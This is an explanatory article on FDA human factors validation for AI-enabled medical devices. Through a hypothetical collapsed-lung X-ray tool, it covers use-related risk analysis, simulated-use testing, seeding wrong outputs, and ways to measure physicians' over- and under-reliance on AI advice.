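The agency also writes that appropriate transparency information has more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. This doesn't show that the device became safer. A physician who is more willing to use the software may also be more willing to follow it when it is wrong.

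### What performance validation leaves out

The FDA distinguishes this work from *performance validation*, the statistical testing of the model. (The draft is not entirely consistent, since one sentence counts human factors validation as part of performance validation.) For performance validation, the maker sets the measures and success criteria in advance, runs the model on data not used to develop it, and compares the outputs with the best available evidence of the patients' true condition. For the X-ray tool, this would produce the table of 1,000 films. The company could report that the software finds 80% of collapsed lungs and leaves about 96% of the other films unflagged.

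Those figures don't depend on what the physicians do, but the number of untreated patients does. If physicians catch eight of the 10 collapses the software misses, two patients in 1,000 go untreated, and if they catch only two, eight do. The chance that a collapse escapes both is the chance that the software misses it multiplied by the chance that the physician then misses it too. Performance validation estimates how often the software misses a collapse, but the company needs a study with users to learn how often physicians then miss it too.

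Reader studies involve users, and the FDA says they are typically the main evidence for AI that helps clinicians make decisions from medical images. But they measure average performance, whereas in a usability evaluation the maker looks for individual failures and their causes so it can change the interface.

### Five errors to look for

The most familiar error is accepting a wrong output. One cause is that checking so rarely finds a mistake. In the X-ray example, a physician would have to examine 92 unflagged films, on average, to find one missed collapse. People who look carefully dozens of times in a row and find nothing are likely to look less carefully the next time. If the AI's result appears before the film, it can also influence what the physician sees. Someone who has just read that there is no collapse has less reason to search the edge of the lung for the thin line that marks one.

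Physicians may also dismiss a correct output, often because of earlier false alarms. The user in the FDA's older example ignored a real overheating warning for this reason. Half of the X-ray tool's flags are false, so scepticism is reasonable. But a flag is most valuable when the physician has not noticed the collapse, which is also when it looks most like a false alarm.

Users can also misread a confidence score. A score of 90 might mean a 90% chance that the lung has collapsed, or it might be an internal value that the model uses only to rank films. Users can misread even well-defined statistics. In an example attached to the draft, the FDA invents a test for "Disease X" that detects 87% of the patients who have the disease and correctly clears 83% of those who don't. Only 56% of positive results are right, because just 20% of the patients in the sample have the disease, but a user could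 easily take a positive result to be about 87% certain. If 2% of patients had the disease and the test worked equally well, fewer than 10% of positive results would be right.

Emergo by UL suggests displaying confidence levels and requiring users to "check the AI's work" when confidence is low. This could help, but users may assume they don't need to check high-confidence outputs, which can also be wrong. It would not help users catch collapses that the X-ray tool misses, because the tool displays a score only when it flags a film.

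Users can easily apply the tool outside its indication, meaning on patients or for purposes the maker did not intend, if the software produces an answer anyway. In a patient lying flat, escaped air tends to collect at the front of the chest, where a standard film shows it poorly. Accident victims often have to lie flat, and they are among the patients most likely to have a collapsed lung. If the software accepts the film and displays its usual "No collapsed lung detected", the physician gets no warning that the result is less reliable than it would be for a patient who was upright.

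Finally, users may not notice that the software has become less accurate. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 films a month and has 25 emergency physicians. It buys a new X-ray machine whose images differ slightly from the old one's, and the software's misses double from 10 a month to 20. Each physician would still encounter fewer than one miss a month and might never hear what happened to that patient, so the increase would look like chance to any one of them.

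The FDA gives two further reasons why users may overlook such a change. When a process is highly automated, people have little to do and so little chance to notice the change. And if the output is a prediction about the patient's future, the professionals who see the patient later may not be the ones who used the device. An hour-long test session can't show whether physicians would detect a slow decline. The risk analysis should therefore name someone responsible for monitoring and include that person's tasks.

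Makers can compare their own list with *Evaluation of Human Factors-Related Risks in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a practical guide that Mathias, Gilbert and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. They identify seven key risks and offer recommendations that fit into the documents makers already prepare, according to the EKFZ for Digital Health, the Dresden research centre where Gilbert works. They also find that current approval requirements only partly address many of these risks. Makers can use the guide to decide what to check, but it doesn't prove that the checks work, as TU Dresden (2026) reports that the team has yet to test its recommendations in pilot projects with actual devices.

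### Four rows of the risk analysis

A full use-related risk analysis for the X-ray tool would run to many rows, including installation and logging in. These four concern reliance:

| User task | Possible use error | Harm that could follow | Measure against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the film is one the software is meant for | Relies on a result for a patient who was lying down | An undetected collapse worsens, and the patient may die | The software withholds its result if the image file records that the patient was lying down |
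| Judge whether "No collapsed lung detected" is right | Accepts the result although the lung has collapsed | The patient goes home or onto a ventilator untreated, and may die | The software shows its result only after the physician has recorded a reading |
| Judge whether "Collapsed lung suspected" is right | Dismisses the flag although the lung has collapsed | As above | If the physician overrules a flag, the software requests an urgent second reading |
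| Judge whether "Collapsed lung suspected" is right | Accepts the flag although the lung has not collapsed | The patient gets an unnecessary chest tube, with possible bleeding, infection or injury to the lung | The software asks for an ultrasound check before treatment, if the patient is stable |

All four rows describe critical tasks, because each error could cause serious harm. The third and fourth rows share a task but need different measures. A message urging physicians to take flags seriously might reduce dismissals but increase unnecessary chest tubes. Listing the two errors separately makes this tradeoff harder to overlook.

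The measures bring new risks. Image files do not always record the patient's position correctly. Physicians who must enter a reading before they see the result may start clicking "normal" without looking, and the company would then have a record of independent readings that never took place. The company should therefore put each measure back into the analysis as a task with possible errors, and test it in formative evaluation before relying on it.

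### When the analysis stops at "read the result"

Suppose the company instead writes a single task, "read the result". The obvious errors are overlooking the result, misreading it or taking it for another patient's. The obvious measures, all sensible, are larger type, stronger colours and the patient's name beside the result. In the validation test, 15 physicians open 10 films each, and all correctly report what the software displayed. The company concludes that people can use the interface safely.

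But a physician who reads "No collapsed lung detected" and sends home a patient with a collapsed lung has performed this task perfectly. Since the analysis doesn't list trusting a wrong output as an error, the company has no reason to put a *seeded error* in the test, meaning a wrong output included deliberately to see whether users catch it. Even if one of the 10 films had a wrong result by chance, the observers would mark physicians correct for reporting it faithfully. The company might also underestimate its critical tasks, which help determine what it must submit to the FDA.

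The omission is hard to spot because the missing task often appears in another document. The engineers' risk file lists a missed collapse as a software failure, probably with "physician reviews the film" as the measure against it. Each document looks complete on its own, but the company is relying on a risk control it has never tested. Someone judging the submission can find the gap by checking whether every measure in the risk file that depends on a person has a matching task in the use-related risk analysis.

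The company's own instructions make the physician's check of the X-ray part of how the product works, and the interface affects that check, for instance through the order in which it shows the X-ray and the software's result. The company might still object that judging an X-ray is medical practice, which physicians learn in training and which has nothing to do with its screen. The objection is partly right, since physicians overlooked collapsed lungs long before any software read X-rays.

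The objection is stronger for films on which the collapse is so faint that few emergency physicians would see it. Redesigning the screen is unlikely to help with those, so the company should stop counting the physician's check as a risk control for them. It would have to improve the model, send more films to a radiologist, or argue that the software's benefits outweigh the residual risk.

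## Running the simulated-use test

After finishing the risk analysis, the maker has to watch people use the product. The analysis for the X-ray tool listed four critical errors of reliance. The validation test has to cover the tasks in which physicians could make those errors, along with every other critical task, such as opening the right patient's film.

The FDA's 2016 guidance describes how to run the test. According to Emergo by UL, the August 2026 version did not fundamentally change these expectations. Anyone quoting the rules in a protocol should still use the 2026 wording and cite the appendices by title, because the appendix letters may have changed.

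### Choosing the participants

The most important rule is that participants represent the people who will use the device, in their physical abilities as well as their jobs. The FDA points out that people with diabetes may have damaged eyes or nerves, so a glucose meter tested only on healthy volunteers may fail the people who need it. A maker that decides not to design for such users should state in the labelling what abilities the device requires.

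The maker's employees should not take part, because they may already know the product or hesitate to criticise it, which could bias the results. In a webinar on the guidance, FDA (2016) staff extended this rule to the maker's partners. The rare exception is a device that only the maker's own staff will use, such as specialised service equipment. Participants should also live in the United States, since differences in clinical practice, units of measurement and language could make results from elsewhere look better or worse. The agency considers exceptions case by case.

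The maker needs at least 15 participants from each distinct user group. The FDA treats groups as distinct if they do different tasks with the device, or if their characteristics would probably affect how they interact with it. Children and adults are one example, and health professionals and lay users are another.

Experienced emergency physicians and trainees do the same tasks with the X-ray tool, but trainees have read far fewer films and are less likely to notice when the software is wrong, which is a good reason to count them as separate groups. Surgeons who see only the result in the patient's record have a different task, so they form a third group. With 15 people per group, the test needs 45 participants. If the company merged the groups and recruited only 15 people, it might end up with four trainees and learn little about the users least able to catch the software's mistakes.

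### Preparing the session

Participants use the final interface, including the labels, instructions and training that the manufacturer will supply with the product. Results from a prototype may not apply if the product has since changed.

The conditions should be realistic enough for the results to hold in actual use. The realism needed depends on the risks. If dim light, competing alarms or interruptions could affect what users do, the maker should reproduce them. For the X-ray tool, this probably means a simulated night shift with phone calls and other patients waiting. A quiet meeting room would remove the time pressure that tempts physicians to accept the result without checking it.

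Simulation is not enough for some devices. The FDA doubts, for example, that testing a home dialysis machine in a conference room would reveal how people use it at home. The maker of such a device tests it in actual use, after simulated tests have shown that this is reasonably safe. This may require an Investigational Device Exemption, the FDA's permission to study an unapproved device on people. The maker can also collect the data during a clinical study, although participants usually get different training and closer supervision than ordinary users do.

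The test includes every critical task, grouped into scenarios that follow the natural order of work. At the July town hall, Maiorana of the FDA said the maker should include all tasks needed for a natural workflow, even noncritical ones. A natural workflow matters a great deal when testing how physicians rely on the software. If a moderator hands a physician a film and asks whether the software is right, the question prompts a check that she might skip at work. It is better to give the physician a patient with chest pain and let her order the X-ray, open it, see the result and decide what to do.

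The maker must also justify how many times each participant uses the device. For a public defibrillator, the FDA wants a single attempt, because a bystander at a real emergency would get only one. Several attempts may be appropriate for a device that people use often and take time to learn, and the maker should collect data on each.

Before the test, the maker defines what counts as success on each task. Otherwise, the analyst could decide afterwards that a doubtful performance was good enough. The definition covers one participant doing one task, not how many participants must succeed. If the software has missed a collapsed lung on an X-ray, success should mean that the physician recognises the collapse and acts on it. Speed should count only where it matters clinically, as with a defibrillator.

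Participants should get the same training as real users, or none if most real users will get none, because the FDA does not regard a test as valid if the training differs. Some time must also pass between the training and the test, because people forget. FDA staff gave one hour as the minimum, and the guidance suggests a day or more if forgetting could create a risk. A physician might first use the X-ray tool weeks after a short online course, so a test after only a lunch break would make the course look more effective than it is.

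The FDA encourages makers to submit a draft protocol through its Pre-Submission programme before running the test. Submitting a draft costs much less than repeating a study with 45 physicians.

### During the session

The moderator lets participants use the device as independently and naturally as possible. Manufacturers can ask participants to think aloud in formative evaluations, but the FDA does not accept this in a validation test because it doesn't reflect how people use a device. With an AI product, thinking aloud could also hide overreliance on the software, since a physician who has to explain why she agrees with it will probably look at the image first.

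Participants should have the instructions if users would have them at hand in real life, but the moderator must not tell participants to read them. If users could call a help line, participants may too, as long as the person who answers is outside the room and does not guide them through the test.

### Three kinds of data

Observers record use errors, repeated attempts, apparent confusion and *close calls*, in which a user makes an error or has difficulty that could cause harm but recovers in time. For example, a physician might start to discharge a patient, look at the film again and cancel the discharge. Observers record this because another physician might not look again.

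Some critical tasks consist of knowing something, which is hard to observe. The FDA gives the example of knowing not to use a device in an oxygen-rich environment. Watching people use the device in a room the maker has declared oxygen-rich would probably not produce meaningful results, so the maker asks them about the restriction instead. The questions should be open and neutral. For the X-ray tool, the maker could ask users "Which patients is this software for?" but not "Is it safe to use this on a patient who is lying down?", which gives away the answer.

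After participants finish all the scenarios, an interviewer asks them about the device as a whole, then about each critical task, and then about every error or close call the observers recorded, without judging the answers. Interviews cannot replace observation, because a participant may make several errors and have no complaints. But the FDA finds it more common for participants to make no errors on critical tasks and still describe something confusing that could have led to one. For the X-ray tool, these remarks could be the most valuable data in the study. For example, a physician might agree with 10 correct results and then mention that she stopped looking at the films after the third.

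### From an error to its cause

The maker combines the three kinds of data to find the root cause of each problem. In the webinar, Shannon Hoste of the FDA described a sequence in which the user perceives the device's output, makes sense of it, decides what to do and acts. An error becomes visible only when the user acts, so analysts work backwards from the action, asking whether the user noticed the information and then whether they understood it.

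Two people can make the same error for different reasons. Suppose two of the 15 experienced physicians accept "No collapsed lung detected" on a film that shows a collapse. The software hides its result until they record their own reading, so one of them clicked "normal" without looking at the film, to get to the result sooner. The other studied the film and did not see the collapse. The interface helped cause the first error by accepting a reading from someone who had never enlarged the film, and the company could change that. It is less clear that any change to the screen would have helped the second physician.

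The remedy also affects how much more testing the maker has to do. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a participant setting up a dialysis machine connects the fresh and used fluid to the wrong ports, because the containers look alike and the connectors are identical. The FDA lists another validation test to check whether more distinctive labels work, but lists none for connectors that make the wrong connection impossible.

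After most changes, though, including changes to instructions or training, the maker has to test again to check that the change works and has not created a new risk. The retest can be limited to the parts of the interface that the change affects. For the X-ray tool, the company would need to check that physicians who must enlarge the film actually look at it, and that the extra step doesn't delay treatment of patients who are about to collapse.

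Sometimes the test itself causes a participant's error. The FDA describes a participant who did not check a component's expiry date because he did not expect to find expired components in a study. The maker may call this a *test artifact* and leave the design alone. But if the maker explains many errors this way, the test conditions may have been too unrealistic, and the maker might have to repeat the test.

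With AI, this category is easy to misuse. A physician who has accepted a wrong result may well explain, "I assumed the software worked." Her case resembles that of the expired component, but she would probably make the same assumption in a hospital, and the company needs to know that. The company should call the error an artifact only if it has evidence that physicians trust the software less at work than they did in the test.

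When serious errors persist after all this, the FDA accepts the residual risk only if the maker shows that it cannot practicably reduce the errors further and that the device's benefits outweigh the risk. The case of the people who skipped the disinfectant wipe met both conditions. A maker cannot meet them by promising to fix a known flaw in the next version.

The company could try this argument for the physician who looked and saw nothing. It can probably show that another redesign would not help. The benefits are harder to establish. Every participant used the software, so the test provides no evidence of how many collapses physicians would have missed without it. That evidence has to come from another source, such as a reader study.

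### Where the minimum of 15 comes from

According to Citeline's *Human Factors*, the FDA was already advising makers in 2009 to include at least 15 people in summative tests. In its 2016 guidance, the agency supports that figure with a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people with varying experience of computers and of the program being studied tested the software. Faulkner then calculated what share of the known usability problems smaller samples would have found, using 100 samples of each size.

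| People in the sample | Problems found by the worst sample | Problems found on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 86% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 15 | 90% | 97% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% |
| 30 | 97% | 99% |

The worst sample of five missed nearly half the problems, and the worst sample of 15 missed a tenth. Doubling the sample from 15 to 30 raised the average share of problems found by only two percentage points. The FDA concludes that 15 is a practical minimum, but that some device types may need more.

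The agency does not claim that 15 participants is the statistically correct number. Formulas for choosing a sample size assume that the chance of running into a problem is known and is the same for every participant, and that finding one problem does not affect the chance of finding another. The FDA writes that none of these assumptions holds in the real world. A test needs more participants when the problems are subtle or the users are highly skilled, but the maker cannot know beforehand how subtle the problems are.

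Faulkner's software also differs greatly from a medical AI. Her percentages give every problem the same weight, so a sample could find 97% of the problems and miss the only one that could kill somebody. The percentages also leave out any problem that nobody had found.

### What 15 users cannot show

If a fraction *p* of all users would make a certain error, the chance that none of 15 randomly sampled participants makes it is (1 − *p*)^15, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^15.

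| Share of users who would make the error | Chance that at least one of 15 makes it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 14% |
| 5% | 54% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 20% | 96% |

A test with 15 users has about a one in five chance of missing an error that one user in 10 would make. It will usually miss an error that one user in 100 would make, and such an error could still hurt many patients if thousands of people use the device.

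By the same formula, if 18% of users would make the error, there is still about a 5% chance that all 15 participants avoid it. A test without a single error therefore rules out only rates above about 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 5%, the maker would need 59 users without an error, and to show that it is below 1%, it would need 299. Real samples may be less informative, because physicians who volunteer to test software are not a random sample of physicians.

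Even when the test finds errors, it gives only a rough estimate of how often they occur. If six of 15 physicians accept a missed collapse, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 68%.

The FDA treats the test as qualitative and does not ask makers to estimate such rates, because the purpose is to find the part of the interface behind an error and improve it. This approach works well for a confusing purge screen. Once the maker has seen the screen confuse one user, they know what to fix, and it hardly matters how many others would have been confused.

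The answer is less convincing for reliance. Physicians will accept some wrong outputs whatever the screen looks like, so the rate matters. If six of 15 physicians accept a miss in the test, the company learns that over-reliance happens and perhaps why, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 68%. Since the X-ray tool misses 10 collapses in every 1,000 films, that range means about two to seven untreated patients per 1,000 films.

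### How the X-ray tool could pass

Suppose the company follows the protocol carefully. It recruits 45 people from the three groups, gives them the standard online course and waits two days. The emergency physicians then each work through 10 patients in a noisy mock-up of an emergency department, while the surgeons make decisions from the results in the patients' records. The company includes all four reliance errors in its risk analysis and defines success as making the right decision about the patient. Everyone succeeds on every task, and nobody reports any difficulty.

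Quite possibly, every result the software displayed was correct. The company may have chosen clear cases to keep the scenarios manageable. Even if it picked 10 films at random and used them for everyone, there is a 60% chance that the software was right on all 10, and a 90% chance that the set included no missed collapse. When the software is always right, a physician who copies its answer makes the same decisions as one who reads the film, so a test that defines success as the right decision does not distinguish between them. Adding participants would not help, because even with 59 or 299 physicians, the company would not have seen anyone respond to a wrong result.

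A reviewer could object to this test because the FDA writes that makers should include rare scenarios in which an error could cause serious harm, as appropriate to the severity, and a missed collapse is such a scenario. But the guidance does not state that participants must see wrong outputs, and the company could reply that each physician performed the critical task of judging the result 10 times. The reviewer would have to check the list of films to notice the omission.

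The session is also too short for habits to form. With this software, physicians see about 92 unflagged films for every missed collapse. At one film a minute, they would reach the first miss after an hour and a half, and they would need far longer to learn from experience that negative results are nearly always right. Repeated sessions over several weeks would be more realistic, and the FDA's rules allow them, but busy physicians are expensive to recruit even once.

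Participants are probably also more alert than they would be at work. They know that someone is watching and that the study is about an AI product, so they have good reason to examine each film carefully. The FDA's warning about unrealistically careful participants concerns formative evaluations, but participants have the same reasons to be careful in a validation test.

The company could find some signs of over-reliance even in this test. It could record whether physicians enlarged each film before entering a reading, and interviewers could ask how they decided whether to agree with the software. A physician who never enlarged a film, or who says the software's result was good enough for her, has revealed a problem even if she made no errors. But the company has to seed errors in the software's results to see what happens when the software is wrong.

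## Measuring whether users rely on the AI at the right times

The company behind the X-ray tool can repair its test by including films on which the software is wrong. But a physician who gives the wrong answer on such a film may have read it correctly and changed her mind when she saw the software's result, or she may have missed the collapse before the result appeared. The software did harm only in the first case, and the company can't tell which case occurred if the test records only final answers.

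### The share kept and the share corrected

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, collect two answers to each case, one before the user sees the AI's output and one after. They then calculate two measures:

- The *share kept* covers cases in which the user was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the percentage of these in which the user's final answer is still right.
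- The *share corrected* covers cases in which the user was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the percentage of these in which the user's final answer is right.

Schemmer and colleagues call the share kept relative self-reliance and the share corrected relative AI reliance. A low share kept is a sign of over-reliance, and a low share corrected is a sign of under-reliance. The ideal is 100% on both, but they doubt anyone will reach it, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to recognise.

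Neither measure counts cases in which the user and the AI agree from the start. If a physician reads a film as clear and the software also finds nothing, her unchanged answer doesn't show whether she relied on the software or on herself. Excluding such cases is reasonable for measuring reliance, but when the physician and the software both miss a collapse, the patient goes untreated and neither measure changes. The company should therefore also report final accuracy.

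### The X-ray test with seeded errors

Suppose 15 experienced emergency physicians each read 40 films, and the software is wrong on 10 of them. The interface already hides the software's result until the physician has recorded a reading, so the company can collect first readings without changing the product. Assume that the physicians' first readings are right 80% of the time, both on films the software gets right and on films it gets wrong, and that no physician changes an answer the software agrees with.

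| | Software wrong | Software right |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 150 | 450 |
| Right at first | 120 | 360 |
| Wrong at first | 30 | 90 |
| Answers changed after seeing the result | 36 right answers given up | 63 wrong answers corrected |
| Right at the end | 84 (56%) | 423 (94%) |

The physicians kept 84 of 120 right answers and corrected 63 of 90 wrong ones, so both shares are 70%.

Their accuracy over the whole test is 84.5%, but that figure is a poor guide to their accuracy in use, because the software was wrong on 25% of the test films and is wrong on only 5% of films in use. At the real error rate, the physicians would be right on 0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 56% = 92.1% of films. That is much better than their 80% accuracy without the software, but worse than the software's 95% accuracy on its own.

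The 70% kept is also uncertain because the 120 answers come from only 15 physicians, some of whom are more inclined than others to defer to software. Each physician supplies an average of eight answers. If answers from the same physician have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.4 times what it would be if all the answers were independent, so the 120 answers give only as much precision as 50 independent ones. This widens the 95% confidence interval from 62%–78% to about 57%–83%.

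Adding physicians would help more than adding films. If each of the 15 saw 30 wrong outputs instead of 10, their answers would give about as much information as 64 independent ones. With 30 physicians and 10 wrong outputs each, the figure would be 100. The FDA's minimum of 15 users is meant for finding problems, so a company that wants a precise estimate should expect to recruit more.

An average can also hide the error that matters most. Suppose five of the wrong outputs are missed collapses and five are false flags, and the physicians' first answers are right 60 times in each group. They might keep 54 of those 60 answers when the AI gives a false flag, but only 30 of 60 when it misses a collapse. The total is still 84 of 120, but the physicians give up half their correct readings in the cases where a patient could die. The company should report the two kinds of error separately.

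### Why agreement rates and trust scores do not suffice

A company could collect agreement rates much more cheaply, since the software can log how often users accept its output. In the X-ray test, the physicians' final answers matched the software's on 489 of 600 readings, or 81.5%. Physicians who accepted 81.5% of the outputs at random would have the same agreement rate, but they would accept about 122 of the 150 wrong outputs instead of 66, and they would be right on 66% of the readings instead of 84.5%.

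Trust questionnaires are a less direct measure of what users do. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that taking the advice is still the best option. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers about how far they relied on an AI system explained about 18% of the variation in how much they followed its advice. Even if the answers predicted this perfectly, they would not be enough, because a test needs to show whether people follow the advice when it is right. Questionnaires are still useful in the interview after the test, when the company is looking for the cause of an error.

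Researchers have not settled on a standard set of measures either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments selected for measuring appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten used the share corrected and nine used the share kept. Others counted how often people accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice, without considering what those people would have answered alone. In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, so a company shouldn't use the results to predict how emergency physicians will behave.

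Merging the measures into a single score also loses information. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but participants still overrode wrong advice about 40% of the time.

### Spotting errors and being willing to override

If physicians begin to reject more wrong outputs, they may have become better at spotting errors, or they may have become more suspicious. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, distinguishes these explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who supervise AI, with an error by the AI as the "signal". *Sensitivity* is how well the person detects such errors, and *response bias* is how readily the person reports one on given evidence.

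The calculation needs two proportions. In the X-ray test, the physicians rejected 84 of 150 wrong outputs, a hit rate (H) of 56%. They also rejected 27 of 450 correct outputs, a false alarm rate (F) of 6%. The usual formulas, as Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give them, are:

- sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
- response threshold: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. For the physicians, d′ is about 1.7 and c is about 0.7. A c of zero would mean no bias either way, so the positive value shows that they need fairly strong evidence before they overrule the software.

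Suppose the company adds a message urging caution, which lowers the threshold to 0.2 but leaves sensitivity unchanged. The physicians would now reject 74% of wrong outputs instead of 56%, but they would also reject 15% of correct outputs instead of 6%. In 1,000 films at the real error rate, they would catch nine more errors and reject about 80 more correct results. To improve one rate without worsening the other, the company has to help physicians tell right outputs from wrong ones, which would raise d′.

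Benk and Miller found that an interface can move the threshold without changing accuracy. They asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, so the signal was the theme rather than an AI error. Some participants had no help, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore evidence but received no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than those without help, while the thresholds of people who only explored the evidence did not differ significantly from those of the unaided group. Participants who knew more about the task performed better, but their thresholds moved just as much. Because these were lay people solving word puzzles, the result is mainly a reason to calculate both accuracy and the threshold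 in a medical test.

### What experiments with wrong outputs have found

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) describes the best-known medical experiment, which tested radiologists with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. According to HealthDay (2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

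Inside Precision Medicine reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the right category almost 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and less than 20% of the time when it was wrong. Radiologists with more than 15 years of experience had a smaller but still large drop, from 82% to 45.5% on average. These figures do not measure how often a radiologist gave up a correct reading, because they compare different mammograms, and some of those with wrong suggestions may have been harder to begin with.

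Another mammography study, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, offers a clue to how this happens. Readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that radiologists also looked less often and for less time in these cases. This suggests that some readers never examined the cancer closely enough to form a view that the AI could overturn. For the X-ray tool, the company could track eye movements or, more cheaply, log how long each film is open.

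*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered critical evaluation of its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave one group the unaltered recommendations and gave the other a version with errors inserted into three of the six.

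The physicians offered sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with an interval of about 8 to 20. The effect on the faulty cases was presumably larger than this average, since half the cases contained no inserted error. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, so some physicians in the faulty-advice group may never have seen an error. GPT-4o is an old model, but that hardly weakens the result, because the researchers chose the errors. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians would have done better alone.

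Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did collect first answers in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw an AI's answer with passages from its sources, and could then revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and only one got worse.

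Despite this gain, the physicians gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, keeping 31 of 48 (64.6%). When it was right, they corrected 110 of their 171 wrong answers (64.3%). The confidence interval for the share kept is wide (51% to 78%) because only 48 of the 736 decisions tested it. The researchers used the AI's natural errors, which were uncommon. Such errors will become rarer as models improve, so studies that don't deliberately include errors will provide even less evidence about what happens when the AI is wrong.

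### How many errors to seed

If the company used the real 5% error rate, a set of 40 films would contain two wrong outputs. Fifteen physicians would then provide about 24 answers for calculating the share kept, and a result of 70% would have an interval of roughly 51% to 89%. At that error rate, each physician would have to read 200 films to encounter 10 wrong outputs and 1,000 to encounter 10 missed collapses.

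Experimenters therefore include far more AI errors than users would meet at work. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that judged whether hotel reviews were fake. It was normally right 86% of the time, but they selected reviews so that it was right on exactly half. In Dratsch's study, the suggestions were wrong on 30% of the mammograms in the main set.

The drawback is that participants who notice several errors will probably start checking more carefully. An emergency physician who might catch one mistake in a week of work could catch several in an hour of testing, so the X-ray test probably overstates the share kept. It may also understate the share corrected, because someone who has just seen the software fail is less willing to follow it when it is right.

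Several methods can limit this, but none eliminates it. Dratsch and colleagues started with a run of correct outputs, which gives participants some time to build trust. The registration for the Pakistani trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes subtle but detectable errors and a random order that stops participants from spotting a pattern. Chanda and colleagues did not mention in their invitations that the AI would sometimes be wrong, and never told participants whether a particular answer was correct. A company that withholds this information should explain it afterwards, especially to physicians who will later use the product.

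The company can also check its own data for a change in vigilance. If physicians accept most of the wrong outputs early in the session and few of the later ones, the early responses are probably closer to what would happen in a hospital. Another option is to give half the physicians four wrong outputs and the other half 10. If the group with fewer wrong outputs keeps a smaller share of its right answers, the share in a hospital is probably lower than in either group.

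The choice of errors matters as much as the number. A company that invents them can easily make them too obvious, perhaps without meaning to. Drawing them at random from the software's real mistakes, which the company should have from performance validation, is better. Random selection also keeps any weakness of the model in the test, such as poor results on patients who have not yet received a chest tube.

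### Whether users answer first, and what to compare them with

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked people for an answer before showing them the AI's. Researchers cannot directly calculate the share kept and the share corrected without that first answer. But committing to an answer can change behaviour. A physician who has recorded "collapsed lung" has already examined the film and may be reluctant to contradict herself a minute later.

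This does no harm in testing the X-ray tool, because its users have to record a reading anyway. It would be a mistake for the head-scan software if it displays its result as soon as the doctor opens the scan. The test would then add a safeguard that the real interface lacks and could make the product look safer than it is.

For such a product, the company can randomly assign each scan to be read with the AI by some doctors and without it by others. If doctors get 80% of the scans right without the AI and 56% of the same scans right when it shows a wrong result, the wrong results lower their accuracy by 24 percentage points. The company can't tell which doctors changed their minds on which scans. But if a wrong output never helps anyone reach the right answer, doctors keep 56 ÷ 80, or 70%, of the right answers they would have given without the AI, the same share as in the X-ray test.

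The two-answer method also cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of thinking again, as Chanda and colleagues point out. A physician might correct herself on a second look without the AI, so the company could ask for a second answer without AI on some films and subtract those changes. The first answer is also useless if the physician clicked "normal" without looking at the film.

It is also unclear whether AI works better in practice as a first or a second opinion. *AI Consilium*, a benchmark study from October 2026, describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians used AI in one of these two ways. According to *AI Consilium*, both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone.

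The choice of denominator can make the same automation bias look rare or common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts assessed whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, and in 38 of 560 readings with AI they gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one. The paper reports this as an automation bias rate of about 7%. But the 560 include every reading in which the AI was right, and those could not have produced the error. The experts switched to the AI's side only 67 times, and more than half of those switches were for the worse. Anyone reading a low automation bias rate in a submission should therefore check the denominator.

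### What a reader study can hide

Reader studies are the usual evidence for software that analyzes medical images, and they are the right way to test whether physicians diagnose more accurately with it. They typically cover many more cases than a usability test and include a baseline of physicians working without the software. The company sizes them to estimate accuracy with a known margin of error.

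In 1,000 films at the real error rate, the X-ray tool's correct outputs would lead physicians to fix 133 wrong readings, and its wrong outputs would lead them to change 12 right readings to wrong ones. The study would report that average accuracy rose from 80% to 92.1%, but that figure would not show the 12 new errors.

The result would hardly change if reliance were much worse. If the physicians gave up every correct reading that the software contradicted, instead of keeping 70% of them, their accuracy would still be 89.3%, more than nine points above their unaided score. Physicians who copied the software without looking at a film would score highest, at 95%. A reader study with average accuracy as its main result can therefore reward the behaviour that a reliance test is supposed to detect.

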